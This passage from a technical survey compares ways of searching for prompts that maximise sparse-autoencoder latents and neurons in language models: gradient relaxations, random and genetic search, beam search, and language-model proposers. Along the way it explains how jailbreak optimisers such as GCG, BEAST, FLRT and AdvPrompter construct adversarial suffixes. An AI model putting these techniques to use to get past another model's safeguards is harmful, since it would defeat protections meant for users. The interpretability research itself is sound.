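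The difficulty in both cases is the gap between the continuous solution and the available tokens. In the toy example, gradient ascent from $(1, 0)$ passes through $(3, 2)$, where the activation is 9. The closest token to that point is $(2, 0.5)$, with an activation of 3, so converting to a real token loses two-thirds of the activation. Further ascent would raise the continuous score, but no token in the example has an activation above 3. A high score in embedding space may be very weak evidence of what a real prompt can achieve.

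There is little direct evidence on how relaxation methods perform on internal features, and what exists is old. Bäuerle and Wexler (2018) reported the loss in conversion that put Thompson and colleagues off this approach, and also had no success with Gumbel-softmax on BERT. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had moderate success with smaller models. None of the main studies on Pythia or Gemma features included a relaxation method. When the objective is a model's output, GBDA and PEZ have generally done worse than token-swapping methods. Zou and colleagues got no exact matches from either on the strings that GCG produced 88% of the time, and both ranked behind GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's jailbreak comparison.

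## Search without gradients: random swaps, evolution and beam search

An optimiser that doesn't use a backward pass avoids misleading gradients and doesn't need the feature to be differentiable, but it has to find promising tokens another way.

### Independent random prompts

Drawing random prompts and keeping the best is a weak way to optimise, because each draw is independent of the earlier results, but it is a useful baseline for the other methods.

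Thompson and colleagues compared random prompts with a corpus scan and with EPO, an evolutionary method that uses gradients. For each of 50 random directions in seven layers of Pythia-12B (every fourth layer from 4 to 28), they scored 1,024 random prompts, scanned 100 million tokens of the Pile and ran EPO. They standardised each of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions before taking the dot product with the direction.

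EPO reached the highest alignments, and the random prompts' alignments were never very high. EPO's lead over the corpus scan depended on unnatural text. EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 had alignments broadly similar to the scan's, and if anything slightly lower.

One EPO run scores 76,800 candidates (300 iterations × 8 prompts × 32 new candidates per prompt), 75 times as many as the random baseline's 1,024. But if the scores of random prompts follow a normal distribution, a larger sample would have helped the baseline very little. The best of 1,024 draws typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 76,800 only about 4.3.

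Thompson and colleagues make a similar argument. They estimate that a result 7.5 standard deviations from the mean would take around a trillion random draws. For a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by that much is

$$P(Z > 7.5) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-14},$$

or one in about 31 trillion. A trillion draws would be enough for roughly 7 standard deviations. Either number rules out random sampling in practice, so the slip matters less than the assumption of normality.

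A sample of 1,024 prompts can't confirm that assumption, because it contains almost nothing from the far tail, and the estimate depends heavily on the tail's shape. If the scores followed an exponential distribution, a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean would turn up once in about 4,900 draws. The best of 1,024 would then typically be more than six standard deviations above the mean, which is hard to reconcile with how poorly the random prompts did. Scores for random directions are plausibly close to normal, since each direction mixes many features. But an SAE latent is off for most text and strongly on for a little of it, so the trillion-draw estimate shouldn't be applied to latents.

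### Scoring every single-token prompt

It's possible to score every one-token prompt, so nobody needs to guess the shape of the tail. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models, networks trained to predict how much people would like a response, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the reply, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

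Their target was a reward, not an internal feature, but the results show that a normal distribution can be a poor description of a network's response to arbitrary tokens. All ten models' score distributions had a longer tail on the high side. In a reward model built on Gemma 2 2B, scores for the tokens shared by all ten models had a mean of −5.28 and a standard deviation of 1.40. The token "LOVE" scored 4.56, about seven standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would produce a score that high about once in a trillion draws, and this vocabulary has only 256,000 tokens.

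The same procedure would provide a known right answer for testing prompt optimisers, which is usually unavailable. A researcher could score every one-token prompt for a latent, then run an optimiser at length one and see how often it finds the true maximum. Christian and colleagues didn't make this comparison, since they used GCG only for replies of two tokens or more. They found that the original GCG tended to loop on replies of two to five tokens, and they adopted modifications from a later variant to prevent it.

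The scan would take little compute for SAE latents. The 256,000 one-token prompts contain 512,000 tokens including the opening markers, about a ninth of the text used for a typical Neuronpedia page for Gemma 2 2B. One scan could also record every latent in every layer. It would work best for latents that respond to particular words, because a latent that needs several words of context may never fire on a single token.

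The best single token's score is also a poor predictor of how high longer prompts can score. On the reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, Christian and colleagues' modified GCG found a short reply, "LIFE" with some asterisks and a full stop, that scored 9.4, about twice the score of "LOVE" alone.

Exhaustive scoring can still help with longer prompts if all but one token stay fixed. In a ten-token prompt, trying every token in the last position ranks all 256,000 swaps exactly. Comparing that ranking with the gradient estimate would show whether the best swap is on GCG's shortlist of 512.

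### Random search by accepted swaps

Random search improves on independent guessing by keeping what has worked:

1. Start from a prompt and score it.
2. Make copies of it, each with one or more tokens replaced at random.
3. Score the copies.
4. If the best copy beats the current prompt, continue from that copy. Otherwise keep the current prompt.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose a feature gains one unit of activation for each of ten positions that holds a suitable token, and 1% of the vocabulary is suitable at each position. An independent random prompt gets all ten right once in $10^{20}$ draws. Random search can fix the positions one at a time. When $k$ positions are still wrong, a random swap fixes one of them with probability $k/1000$, so the expected number of candidates is

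$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{1000}{k} \approx 2{,}900.$$

The saving depends on every correct token raising the score. If the feature responds only when all ten are right, no single swap helps and random search has no more guidance than independent guessing. Random search is also slow when very few tokens are suitable. If a latent fires on only one vocabulary entry and its activation is read at the last of ten positions, a random swap puts that token in the right place once in 2.56 million tries. Maximising the pre-activation may help here too.

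Ben-Tov and Sharif include several gradient-free search methods in their framework. One starts by replacing blocks of four consecutive tokens and shortens the blocks as the search goes on, trying 128 candidates per step. After 50 steps without improvement, it discards the whole prompt and starts again. Another, QCG, makes one random swap in each of 1,024 candidates and keeps a buffer of the 128 best prompts. RAL, the variant of GCG that uses random numbers in place of gradients, also amounts to trying random swaps.

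Replacing a block lets the search escape some local optima that single swaps can't, such as those where two tokens have to change together. This is unlikely to work if only one pair of tokens would raise the activation, since there are about 65 billion possible pairs for any two positions. It is more useful when many pairs would.

### Genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts and combines them. One generation works like this:

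1. Score every prompt in the population.
2. Choose pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores.
3. Cut both parents at the same position and join the start of one to the end of the other. This is crossover.
4. Replace a few tokens in the resulting children at random. This is mutation.
5. Score the children and keep the best prompts from both generations.

Crossover would help, for example, with a latent that fires on "bank", most strongly when the text is about rivers, with the activation read at the last token. Suppose one parent is "the muddy river flowed past the old mill" and the other is "please pay this money into my savings bank". Cutting both before the last word and joining the first part of one to the end of the other gives "the muddy river flowed past the old bank", which has both the right word and the right context. A random swap would have had to find "bank" among 256,000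 tokens, while crossover takes it from a prompt that already scores well. Crossover can also move a word of several tokens whole.

The method has two weaknesses for this task. First, the river prompt has to survive long enough to become a parent, and selection by activation won't favour it if the latent is off when the last word is "mill". Second, crossover stops producing anything new once the population consists of near-copies of one prompt.

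The algorithm's settings determine the balance between crossover and mutation. In experiments to find prompts that provoke toxic replies, *Neural Genetic Search in Discrete Spaces* (2025) used a population of 256, 16 offspring and a mutation rate of 0.01. If that rate applied to each token of a ten-token prompt, about one in ten offspring would contain a mutation, and nearly all the variety would come from recombining the parents.

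Genetic search on activations has a precedent in computer vision. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) combined a genetic algorithm with an image-generating network, and found images that strongly activated units across the layers of several vision networks. The work was partly motivated by neuroscience, where researchers can record how a neuron responds to an image but can't compute its gradient. The result doesn't transfer easily to prompts, because replacing a token can change the meaning of a whole sentence, whereas a small change to an image generator's input produces a small change in the image.

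Unaided evolutionary search has a weaker record on text. *Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* states that evolutionary attacks on safety-trained models have had limited success without gradients or a helper model. One remedy is to let a language model guide the mutations. Genetic Prompt Search, an earlier algorithm cited in *PromptEvolver* (2026), does this using a model's token probabilities.

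### Beam search and the last-token problem

Beam search relies on those probabilities entirely. Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, developed BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) to write jailbreak suffixes one token at a time. With the settings that Cardoso and colleagues used on SAE latents, it goes as follows:

1. Sample 128 different first tokens from the model's predictions. These are the initial beam.
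2. For each prompt in the beam, sample 32 next tokens from the model's predictions and append each to a copy, for 4,096 candidates.
3. Score all the candidates and keep the best 128.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prompts are ten tokens long.
5. Return the best prompt found at any length.

A beam search run scores about 37,000 candidates and needs no backward passes. The forward pass that scores a candidate also gives the next-token probabilities needed to extend it. Because every token comes from the model's predictions, the text tends to stay readable without a fluency penalty.

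A uniform draw from Gemma 2's vocabulary picks any given token with probability 1/256,000. BEAST samples from the model's predictions, so it is more likely than a uniform draw to try a token only if the model gives that token a higher probability than this. It may therefore fail to activate a latent that responds to one rare word, unless the beam happens to contain a context that makes the word likely.

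BEAST never revises a token once it has added it. This is a bigger problem for activations than for jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the model's response comes after the prompt and a fixed closing template, so each appended token adds context for the same measured response. When an activation is read at the last token, each appended token changes the position being measured.

If the beam for Cardoso and colleagues' hypothetical "foo" latent contains "the foo", appending "bar" moves the measurement to "bar", where the latent is off. Appending another "foo" keeps it on. The search therefore keeps "the foo foo", and then "the foo foo foo" for the same reason. It can't test whether "my foo" or "the big foo" would have activated the latent more strongly, because it can only add tokens to the end.

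Scoring by the maximum activation over all positions removes this problem, since earlier activations don't depend on later tokens and appending a token can therefore never lower the score. But every continuation of "the foo" that fails to produce a higher peak then gets the same score, so the beam can fill up with prompts that share one peak and differ only in irrelevant endings. The mean suits appending better, because each new token contributes to the score while the old ones keep their contributions.

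Cardoso and colleagues address this by inserting tokens in the middle as well as appending them. When ADAPT builds its starting prompts, it also inserts tokens sampled from the model's predictions at random positions. Inserting "big" into "the foo" gives "the big foo", with "foo" still last, and the score shows directly whether the new context helps. Their validation experiments covered the gradient estimate, the starting prompt and fluency, so we don't know how much the insertions contribute to ADAPT's results. BEAST slightly outperformed GCG in the last layers without insertions.

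### Logit swaps, insertions and deletions

The same predictions can supply edits to a finished prompt. For a logit swap at position $i$, the optimiser samples a replacement from

$$p(\,\cdot \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the model's distribution over the next token given everything before that position. An insertion samples from the same kind of distribution but pushes the later tokens one place to the right. A deletion removes a token and closes the gap, so it involves no sampling.

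These edits are chosen without regard to the text that follows them. In "the cat sat", a logit swap replaces "cat" with a word likely to follow "the", whether or not it fits before "sat". The new text may read badly from that point on. Scoring selects edits for their effect on the activation, but keeping the text fluent would require a fluency penalty.

Getting next-token probabilities also takes extra computation when the target feature is in an early layer. An optimiser that uses only the activation in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B can stop the forward pass there, but it has to run all 26 layers to get the probabilities.

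Insertions and deletions may help with important words that consist of two tokens, which Thompson and colleagues found to be a troublesome source of local optima for single swaps. For example, "subsystem" is split into "sub" and "system". Once "sub" is in the prompt, the model may well predict "system" next, so a logit insertion has a good chance of completing the word. A uniform swap would draw "system" once in 256,000 tries on average. The search still has to keep the prompt while it contains only "sub", which is easier with a population than with a single current prompt. Thompson and colleagues suggested adding insertions and deletions to EPO, which originally kept prompt length fixed.

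Thompson and Sklar later included these edits in FLRT, a jailbreak optimiser. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) searches for text that elicits chosen behaviours, using a version of FLRT that picks one kind of edit for each batch of candidates and can apply it several times to each candidate. Making several edits at once gives it another chance to escape a local optimum. Cardoso and colleagues added similar edits to the version of EPO they tested on SAE latents, and limited the length to 8–15 tokens. ADAPT's main loop divides its steps between the two kinds of swap.

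| Edit | FLRT in *BLOOM-WILT* | EPO in Cardoso and colleagues | ADAPT's main loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swap | – | 50% | 50% |
| Gradient-free swap | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Append | 50% | – | – |
| Insert | 17% | 15% | – |
| Delete | 17% | 15% | – |

Half of FLRT's edits append tokens, which makes sense when the target is the model's output. If the target were an activation read at the last token, those edits would run into the "foo foo foo" problem, and it would be better to insert tokens instead. ADAPT mostly keeps the prompt length fixed, but if a starting prompt is shorter than ten tokens, logit-swap steps insert tokens in the middle until it's long enough.

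### What nobody has tried on neurons and latents

Two of the four gradient-free methods, independent random prompts and beam search, have been tested directly on internal features of language models. Random prompts were tested on directions in Pythia-12B, and beam search on SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B. None of the main studies ran random search with accepted swaps, or a genetic algorithm with crossover, on a neuron or an SAE latent. Graham and colleagues compared GCG and EPO variants with GPT-4o, human-written text and dataset examples. BEAST was the only fully gradient-free method that Cardoso and colleagues used. Ben-Tov and Sharif benchmarked 14 optimisers, including random search, QCG and RAL, but on jailbreaks and text-embedding models. None of the 14 relies on crossover.

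The closest work to a gradient-free search on neurons is *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025), which uses two small models that read amino-acid sequences as text. The procedure starts from a random sequence, masks some of its amino acids and runs the model with the target neuron's activation artificially raised. It then fills the masked positions by sampling from the altered predictions. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the sequence with the highest activation. Raising the neuron's activation steers the proposals towards the target, so this is more informed than random search. Proteins are also a much easier search space, because there are only about 20 standard amino acids, compared with 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary.

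The only hint that random swaps can raise an SAE latent's activation comes from Cardoso and colleagues' test of the gradient estimate, in which some uniformly sampled tokens raised it. But GCG had produced the prompts in that test, so we can't tell whether random swaps alone would have raised the activation as much.

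## Language models as writers of candidate prompts

A language-model proposer writes or rewrites a whole prompt, whereas beam search and logit swaps use a language model's predictions to choose one token at a time. The simplest proposer is given a description of the feature and some passages that activate it, writes a few prompts, and gets no feedback on their scores. Other proposers work inside a search loop, where they are given the prompts that have scored well and suggest new ones. Researchers can also train a proposer specifically to produce prompts that hit a target.

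Cardoso and colleagues excluded methods that call a language model through an API from their comparison, judging them too expensive to run for every latent. Most of the direct evidence on SAE latents therefore comes from Graham and colleagues, who tested one proposer without feedback and two inside EPO.

### Writing from a description

In that study, GPT-4o proposed candidates in a single round. For each latent, it received Neuronpedia's description, which another language model had generated, and the top dataset examples in order of activation. Its instructions were to look for common themes, jargon and writing style, write down its reasoning, and then write several candidates of one or two fluent sentences. The candidates read well, but plain EPO reached a higher activation on 97.3% of the latents compared.

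GPT-4o got low activations on one latent because it wrote prompts to fit Neuronpedia's description, which was misleading. The latent fires mostly on the number "1". EPO never used the description, so it still found prompts that activated the latent strongly. GPT-4o also had the top examples, which must have contained the real trigger, but a stray "1" is much less noticeable than a passage's topic. The instructions made the "1" even easier to miss because they focused on themes and style, and ranked whole passages without identifying which token in each had activated the latent.

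Accurate examples can also be too narrow. The top examples for another latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO got higher activations by naming famous people from the past. A language model that imitates the examples is unlikely to try those names.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured how much a latent's description affects the activation reached by texts written from it. They trained a model, also called SAEExplainer, to describe latents. A language model then wrote texts from its descriptions and from those on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia described one latent in Gemma 2 9B as responding to web development and programming instructions, and a text written from that description gave an activation of 0. SAEExplainer identified the subject as the programming language Dart, and a text written from its description reached 135.54, or 1.68 times the dataset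 maximum of 80.589.

In the second case, a stronger describer, GPT-5, described a latent in Llama 3.1 8B as detecting third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The resulting text contained "checks", "signs" and "sends", and again scored 0. The latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which fits GPT-5's description but is far more specific. A list of invented titles such as "She Hates Paris" scored 12.44, more than four times the dataset maximum of 2.969.

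These cases are hand-picked, but the averages show the same pattern. He and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini throughout the evaluation, so the differences below come from the descriptions. The figures are average activations on the strongest texts, for two layers of each model.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer | 19.0 | 24.7 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
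| Gemma 2 9B, second layer | 50.1 | 69.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer | 4.6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer | 132.3 | 143.0 | 132.2 | 163.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer | 144.0 | 158.2 | 177.2 | 216.6 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini's descriptions with GPT-5's raised the average activation by 38% to 46% in the two smaller models, but did not raise it in one layer of the largest. The average uses raw activations, so latents with larger typical activations count for more. Even so, Graham and colleagues' result for GPT-4o probably understates how well one-shot writing can work with better descriptions. It may also understate how well a newer model could write the prompts, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

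### Two proposers inside EPO

Graham and colleagues developed EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting as variants of EPO. Both run EPO's usual gradient-guided search, interrupting it from time to time with text from a language model. On SAE latents, each run lasted 150 iterations with a population of eight 36-token prompts.

EPO-Assist calls GPT-4o every 50 iterations, so only two or three times per run:

1. List the current candidates in order of activation. GPT-4o gets neither Neuronpedia's description nor any dataset examples.
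2. Ask for new texts of similar length. Some must be grammatical paraphrases of the best candidates, at least one must closely mirror the top candidate, and the others should reflect different guesses about what activates the latent.
3. Trim each text to the required length, from whichever end GPT-4o has marked as expendable.
4. Add the new texts to the population and continue the search.

A wrong description can't mislead GPT-4o in this version. If EPO has found that "1" raises the activation, the top candidates will contain it. But the candidates limit how good GPT-4o's guesses can be, and a population stuck on a weak pattern gives it little useful information.

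EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens using the text on both sides. Every 15 iterations, it does the following:

1. Freeze the 25% of tokens with the highest activations.
2. Freeze each of the remaining tokens with a probability of 25%, to keep some of the sentence's structure.
3. Mask the rest and let LLaDA fill them in.
4. Return the result to the search.

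In a 36-token prompt, this freezes nine tokens because of their activation and about seven at random, leaving about 20 for LLaDA to replace. Unlike logit swaps, LLaDA's replacements depend on the text that follows them.

The first step is weak because a token's activation shows where the latent fires, which may not be the token that causes it to fire. For a latent like the earlier one, which fires on "bank" in text about rivers, "bank" has a high activation and stays, but "river" may have none, so LLaDA can replace it. The random freezing will sometimes protect the right word. This problem should be smallest for latents that respond to single tokens regardless of context.

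### How a rewrite crosses a gap

A latent for famous people might activate more on "Cary Grant" than on "Tom Hanks", where each first name and surname is one token. Starting from "Tom Hanks", a single swap can produce "Cary Hanks" or "Tom Grant". Neither is famous, so both may score lower than "Tom Hanks", and a search that keeps only improvements would stay where it started. A language model asked for another famous actor would write the first name and surname together, changing both tokens at once.

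The advantage grows with the number of tokens that have to change. If a latent responds only to a particular four-token phrase, drawing the tokens uniformly from Gemma 2's vocabulary finds it once in

$$256{,}000^4 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{21}$$

attempts. A language model chooses each token in light of the previous ones. If it gives every token in the phrase a probability of one in ten, it writes the phrase once in 10,000 attempts. At one in two, it needs only 16. A few calls to GPT-4o can therefore cross a gap of this size only when the phrase is fairly predictable, which usually means that the population already points to the right subject.

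The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57% of latents and EPO-Inpainting did so on 60%, which are narrow margins. The comparison counted only prompts within the accepted fluency range, and both variants are designed to make text more fluent, so some of their advantage may come from having more qualifying prompts. Tracing how many winning prompts descended from a rewrite would help settle this.

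### When the proposer knows the target

The ranking reverses on Graham and colleagues' story task. The optimiser may change one sentence in each story to make a model continue the story with a different word. In one story, Max goes hiking in the mountains, and the model has to predict that he reaches the summit "injured" instead of "triumphant". The score is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the wanted word minus its raw score for the unwanted one. EPO changed a sentence about careful preparation to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

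GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories. It received the whole story and both words, which specified the target exactly, and any good writer can make a word a natural continuation without access to the model. An SAE latent, by contrast, is a direction in one particular model, and its description is a guess. The story result is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-4o can activate latents.

GPT-4o's lead also depends heavily on the fluency requirement. Among fluent outputs, it improved the logit difference by 2.41 on average, compared with 1.80 for EPO. Among all outputs, the averages were nearly equal, at 2.39 for GPT-4o and 2.40 for EPO. GPT-4o had 2,639 outputs that were fluent enough to count, compared with 374 for EPO, so it had many more chances to produce a winning output.

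EPO often used shortcuts to reach its scores. In a sample of 20 stories, it inserted the target word in eight. In a story about a healthcare plan where the target was "rash", it mentioned shingles, which made the word's medical meaning more likely. EPO-Assist inserted the target word in only two of 20 stories. It beat EPO on 68.8% of all the stories, even though GPT-4o wasn't given the target word in EPO-Assist and had to work from EPO's candidates.

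Graham and colleagues also compared two proposers inside EPO-Assist, measuring logit differences and not activations:

| Proposer in EPO-Assist | Mean cross-entropy | Mean improvement in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.46 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.38 | 1.71 |

GPT-4o mini concentrated on fluency, while GPT-4o stayed closer to EPO's candidates, as instructed. Among outputs in the accepted range, GPT-4o mini's version won 60% of the time, probably because of the cut-off at a cross-entropy of 9. If each model's cross-entropies were roughly normally distributed, the reported spreads imply that about 40% of GPT-4o's outputs were over the limit, compared with well under 1% of GPT-4o mini's. The comparison shows that a small model can make EPO's text more fluent, but not which model would be better at raising an activation.

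### Newer models with activation feedback

Several later systems use a stronger model to write texts, read the resulting activations and write new texts in response. They are designed to explain latents, so they stop once a description is consistent with the measured activations, even if the activation could still go higher.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop from GPT-5 agents. It starts with four possible descriptions based on a latent's top ten activating examples. It writes a test text for each, measures the activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the description. Neuronpedia described one latent in Qwen3-4B as detecting negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", measured zero activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". A model writing prompts from the original description without feedback could easily have produced only prompts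 that failed to activate the latent.

Han and colleagues tested the final descriptions by having a language model write new sentences from them. A sentence counted as a success if its activation was at least half the highest activation among the top examples. The table gives the success rates for Gemma 2 2B, with ten latents per layer. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions in both columns.

| Layer | One-shot description | SAGE |
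|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 97% |
| 7 | 30% | 80% |
| 11 | 36% | 56% |
| 23 | 28% | 56% |

Across the study's three models, the average success rate rose from 30% to 59%, with a gain in every layer. This is good evidence that feedback helps a language model write activating text, although some of the gain may come from starting with several descriptions. However, success requires an activation ratio of only about 0.5, while the goal in prompt optimisation is usually to exceed 1.

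Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tested each description of a latent with 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 matched controls. After up to four rounds of revision, they ranked the original description against the revised ones on seven measures. A revised description came first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If four revised descriptions compete with one original, a random ranking would put a revised one first 80% of the time, so these percentages are not strong evidence that revision helps. They suggest that stronger models revise better, but the Claude figure is based on only 60 latents.

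The most recent models appear in *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which sets the reverse problem. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and has to find the matching latent among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. It can submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time and see which latents activate. Kimi K3 scored highest overall of the ten agents, at 65.8, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 65.4. Expert-selected latents scored 85.6.

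The agents' choices were nearly as good as the experts' at separating texts about the concept from similar texts (the best agent scored 92.9 and the experts 98.9). The agents could evidently write useful test texts, but Tan and colleagues found that they often misread the resulting measurements. That would also hurt an agent trying to maximise an activation, because it has to work out from the scores which part of a prompt mattered.

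None of these studies compared an agent with GCG or EPO on the same latents, so it is unknown whether a current model with activation feedback would beat those optimisers.

### Training a proposer

Every method described so far starts from scratch for each latent. A trained proposer does much of the work during training and can then write prompts for a new target in a single pass.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such models to make Llama 3.1 8B produce a given string $y$. Training had three stages:

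1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. This is cheap because running the target model forwards is much easier than searching backwards for a prompt.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each target string, and train it to prefer those that make the string more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty on prompts that earlier rounds already favoured.

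The third stage deals with a tendency to settle on one trick. After the second stage, some investigators mostly wrote "repeat after me" followed by the target string. The new reward for a prompt $x$ was

$$r(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{prev}}(x \mid y),$$

where $p_m$ is the target model's probability, $p_{\text{prev}}$ is the probability of the prompt under the earlier investigators, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An investigator that had relied on repetition then found other approaches, such as opening with a topic or summary that leads naturally to the string.

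Li and colleagues' method could be adapted to target activations, though they didn't do this themselves. Running ordinary text through the model would show which latents fire on each passage, and these pairs of passages and latents could be used to train the first stage. The activation $f(x)$ could then replace $\log p_m(y \mid x)$ in the reward. The proposer would probably still converge on a single trick, such as repeating the trigger word.

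The one known attempt at something similar on language model latents was in 2024, when researchers applying EPO to SAE latents also tried an approach based on AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write jailbreak suffixes. They reported briefly that it didn't work for arbitrary features. One likely reason is that latents have less in common than jailbreaks do. A phrase that weakens one refusal may weaken many, but knowing that one latent responds to "can't" doesn't help find prompts for another that responds to Dart. Cardoso and colleagues make a related point when they rule out methods that use prior knowledge to narrow the search.

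SAEExplainer avoids this problem by learning to write descriptions instead of prompts. He and colleagues insert the latent's direction into the model's own activations, which gives the model direct information about each new latent. They first train it on Neuronpedia's descriptions. It then writes several descriptions per latent, another language model writes texts from each one, and each description is scored by the highest activation among its texts. Two rounds of training favour the descriptions that score well. For one latent, the description was initially "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the latent enough. After both rounds, the description specified shipbuilding and the Royal Navy, and all the texts written from it activated the latent enough. The evaluation used latents absent from training, so at least part of what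 the model learned carries over to new ones.

Training on activations directly has worked for proteins. Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features*, trained a model that writes amino-acid sequences to activate 30 chosen SAE latents at once. The reward for a sequence $y$ was

$$R(y) = \frac{\text{number of target latents that fire}}{30} - \left(\frac{L - L^*}{L^*}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{H - H^*}{H^*}\right)^2,$$

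where $L$ is the sequence's length, $H$ is the entropy of its amino-acid composition, and $L^*$ and $H^*$ are target values. The last term discourages repetition. One amino acid repeated throughout has an entropy of zero and a penalty of 1, which cancels the largest possible reward for activating latents.

Across eight sets of latents, the trained models' sequences activated 90% of the targets on average. Steering, which adds the latents' directions to the model's activations as it writes, activated 24%, and natural sequences with the relevant function activated 21%. But Liu and colleagues trained a separate model for each set, so this doesn't show that one model can propose prompts for many targets. The reward also depends only on whether a latent fires, not how strongly.

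The protein task was also easier because sequences could earn partial rewards. A sequence that activates seven of the 30 latents gets a higher reward than one that activates six, so training can make progress from the start. A proposer aiming at one rare latent in a language model would at first get zero reward for almost everything it wrote. Rewarding the pre-activation might help, as it does for GCG.

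## Choosing which candidates survive: greedy search, populations and fluency penalties

After scoring its candidates, an optimiser selects which ones to build on. Keeping only the best one lets the search improve quickly, but a prompt that scores slightly lower may be closer to the pattern that activates the feature most. Optimisers differ in how many prompts they keep and in which candidates they compare with each other.

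| Optimiser | Prompts kept | Who competes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1 | All candidates, on activation |
| GCG in six parallel runs | 6 | Candidates from the same run, on activation |
| EPO | 8 | All candidates, once for each of eight fluency weights |
| ADAPT | 10 or 20 | Candidates from the same group for six places, candidates from all groups for the rest |

### Greedy search and parallel runs

GCG greedily keeps only the best candidate at each step, so it can discard one that could have led to a higher activation later. Suppose the current prompt has an activation of 10. One swap strengthens a weak pattern and raises the activation to 14, while another introduces half of a much stronger pattern and raises it to 12. GCG keeps the prompt at 14 and may never find the stronger pattern.

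The simplest protection is to run GCG several times and take the best result. Cardoso and colleagues did this with six prompts per latent. If each run finds the latent's main pattern with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^6.$$

This is 74% when $p$ is 0.2, but only 6% when $p$ is 0.01. Parallel runs therefore help most with latents on which GCG already succeeds occasionally. The runs also share no information, so a useful token found in one can't help the others.

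### EPO: one winner for each fluency weight

EPO subtracts a fluency penalty from the activation:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda \, \mathrm{CE}(t),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(t)$ is the prompt's mean cross-entropy and $\lambda$ is the weight on fluency. The best weight differs between features, and researchers don't know it in advance. EPO therefore searches with eight weights at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, so that each is about 1.9 times the one before. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used, it works as follows:

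1. Start from eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of $L_\lambda$ and shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt by swapping in one shortlisted token, for 256 children in total.
4. For each of the eight weights, keep the child with the highest $L_\lambda$. One child can win under several weights.
5. Every 30 iterations, restart the population. Draw a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keep the prompt that scores best under it, and drop the other seven.
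6. Stop after 300 iterations.

This method is identical to GCG when it keeps only one prompt and gives the fluency penalty a weight of zero. At any other weight, the penalty affects both the gradient used to produce the shortlist and the score used to decide which new candidates survive.

The fourth step selects with replacement, so a child that wins for one weight can also be chosen for others. Thompson and colleagues found that selecting without replacement performed substantially worse, though they give no figures. A likely reason is that it forces the algorithm to fill some places with second-best prompts. The fifth step uses restarts, which are meant to free the search from local optima. The population gets worse immediately after a restart, but within ten iterations it is typically better than before at every level of fluency.

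A run produces a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts in which none can gain activation without losing fluency. Thompson and colleagues published several. For one, they targeted the model's raw score for "dog" as the next token minus its score for the most likely alternative, which is an output rather than an internal feature. They rejected any prompt that contained "dog". The table shows four of the seven prompts on this frontier. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. The values in the last three columns are calculated by applying EPO's formula to the published figures.

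| Prompt | Logit difference | Perplexity | $L$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ | $L$ at $\lambda = 1$ | $L$ at $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −44.4 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 91 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −44.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −50.1 |
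| canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.7 | −4.2 | −83.6 |

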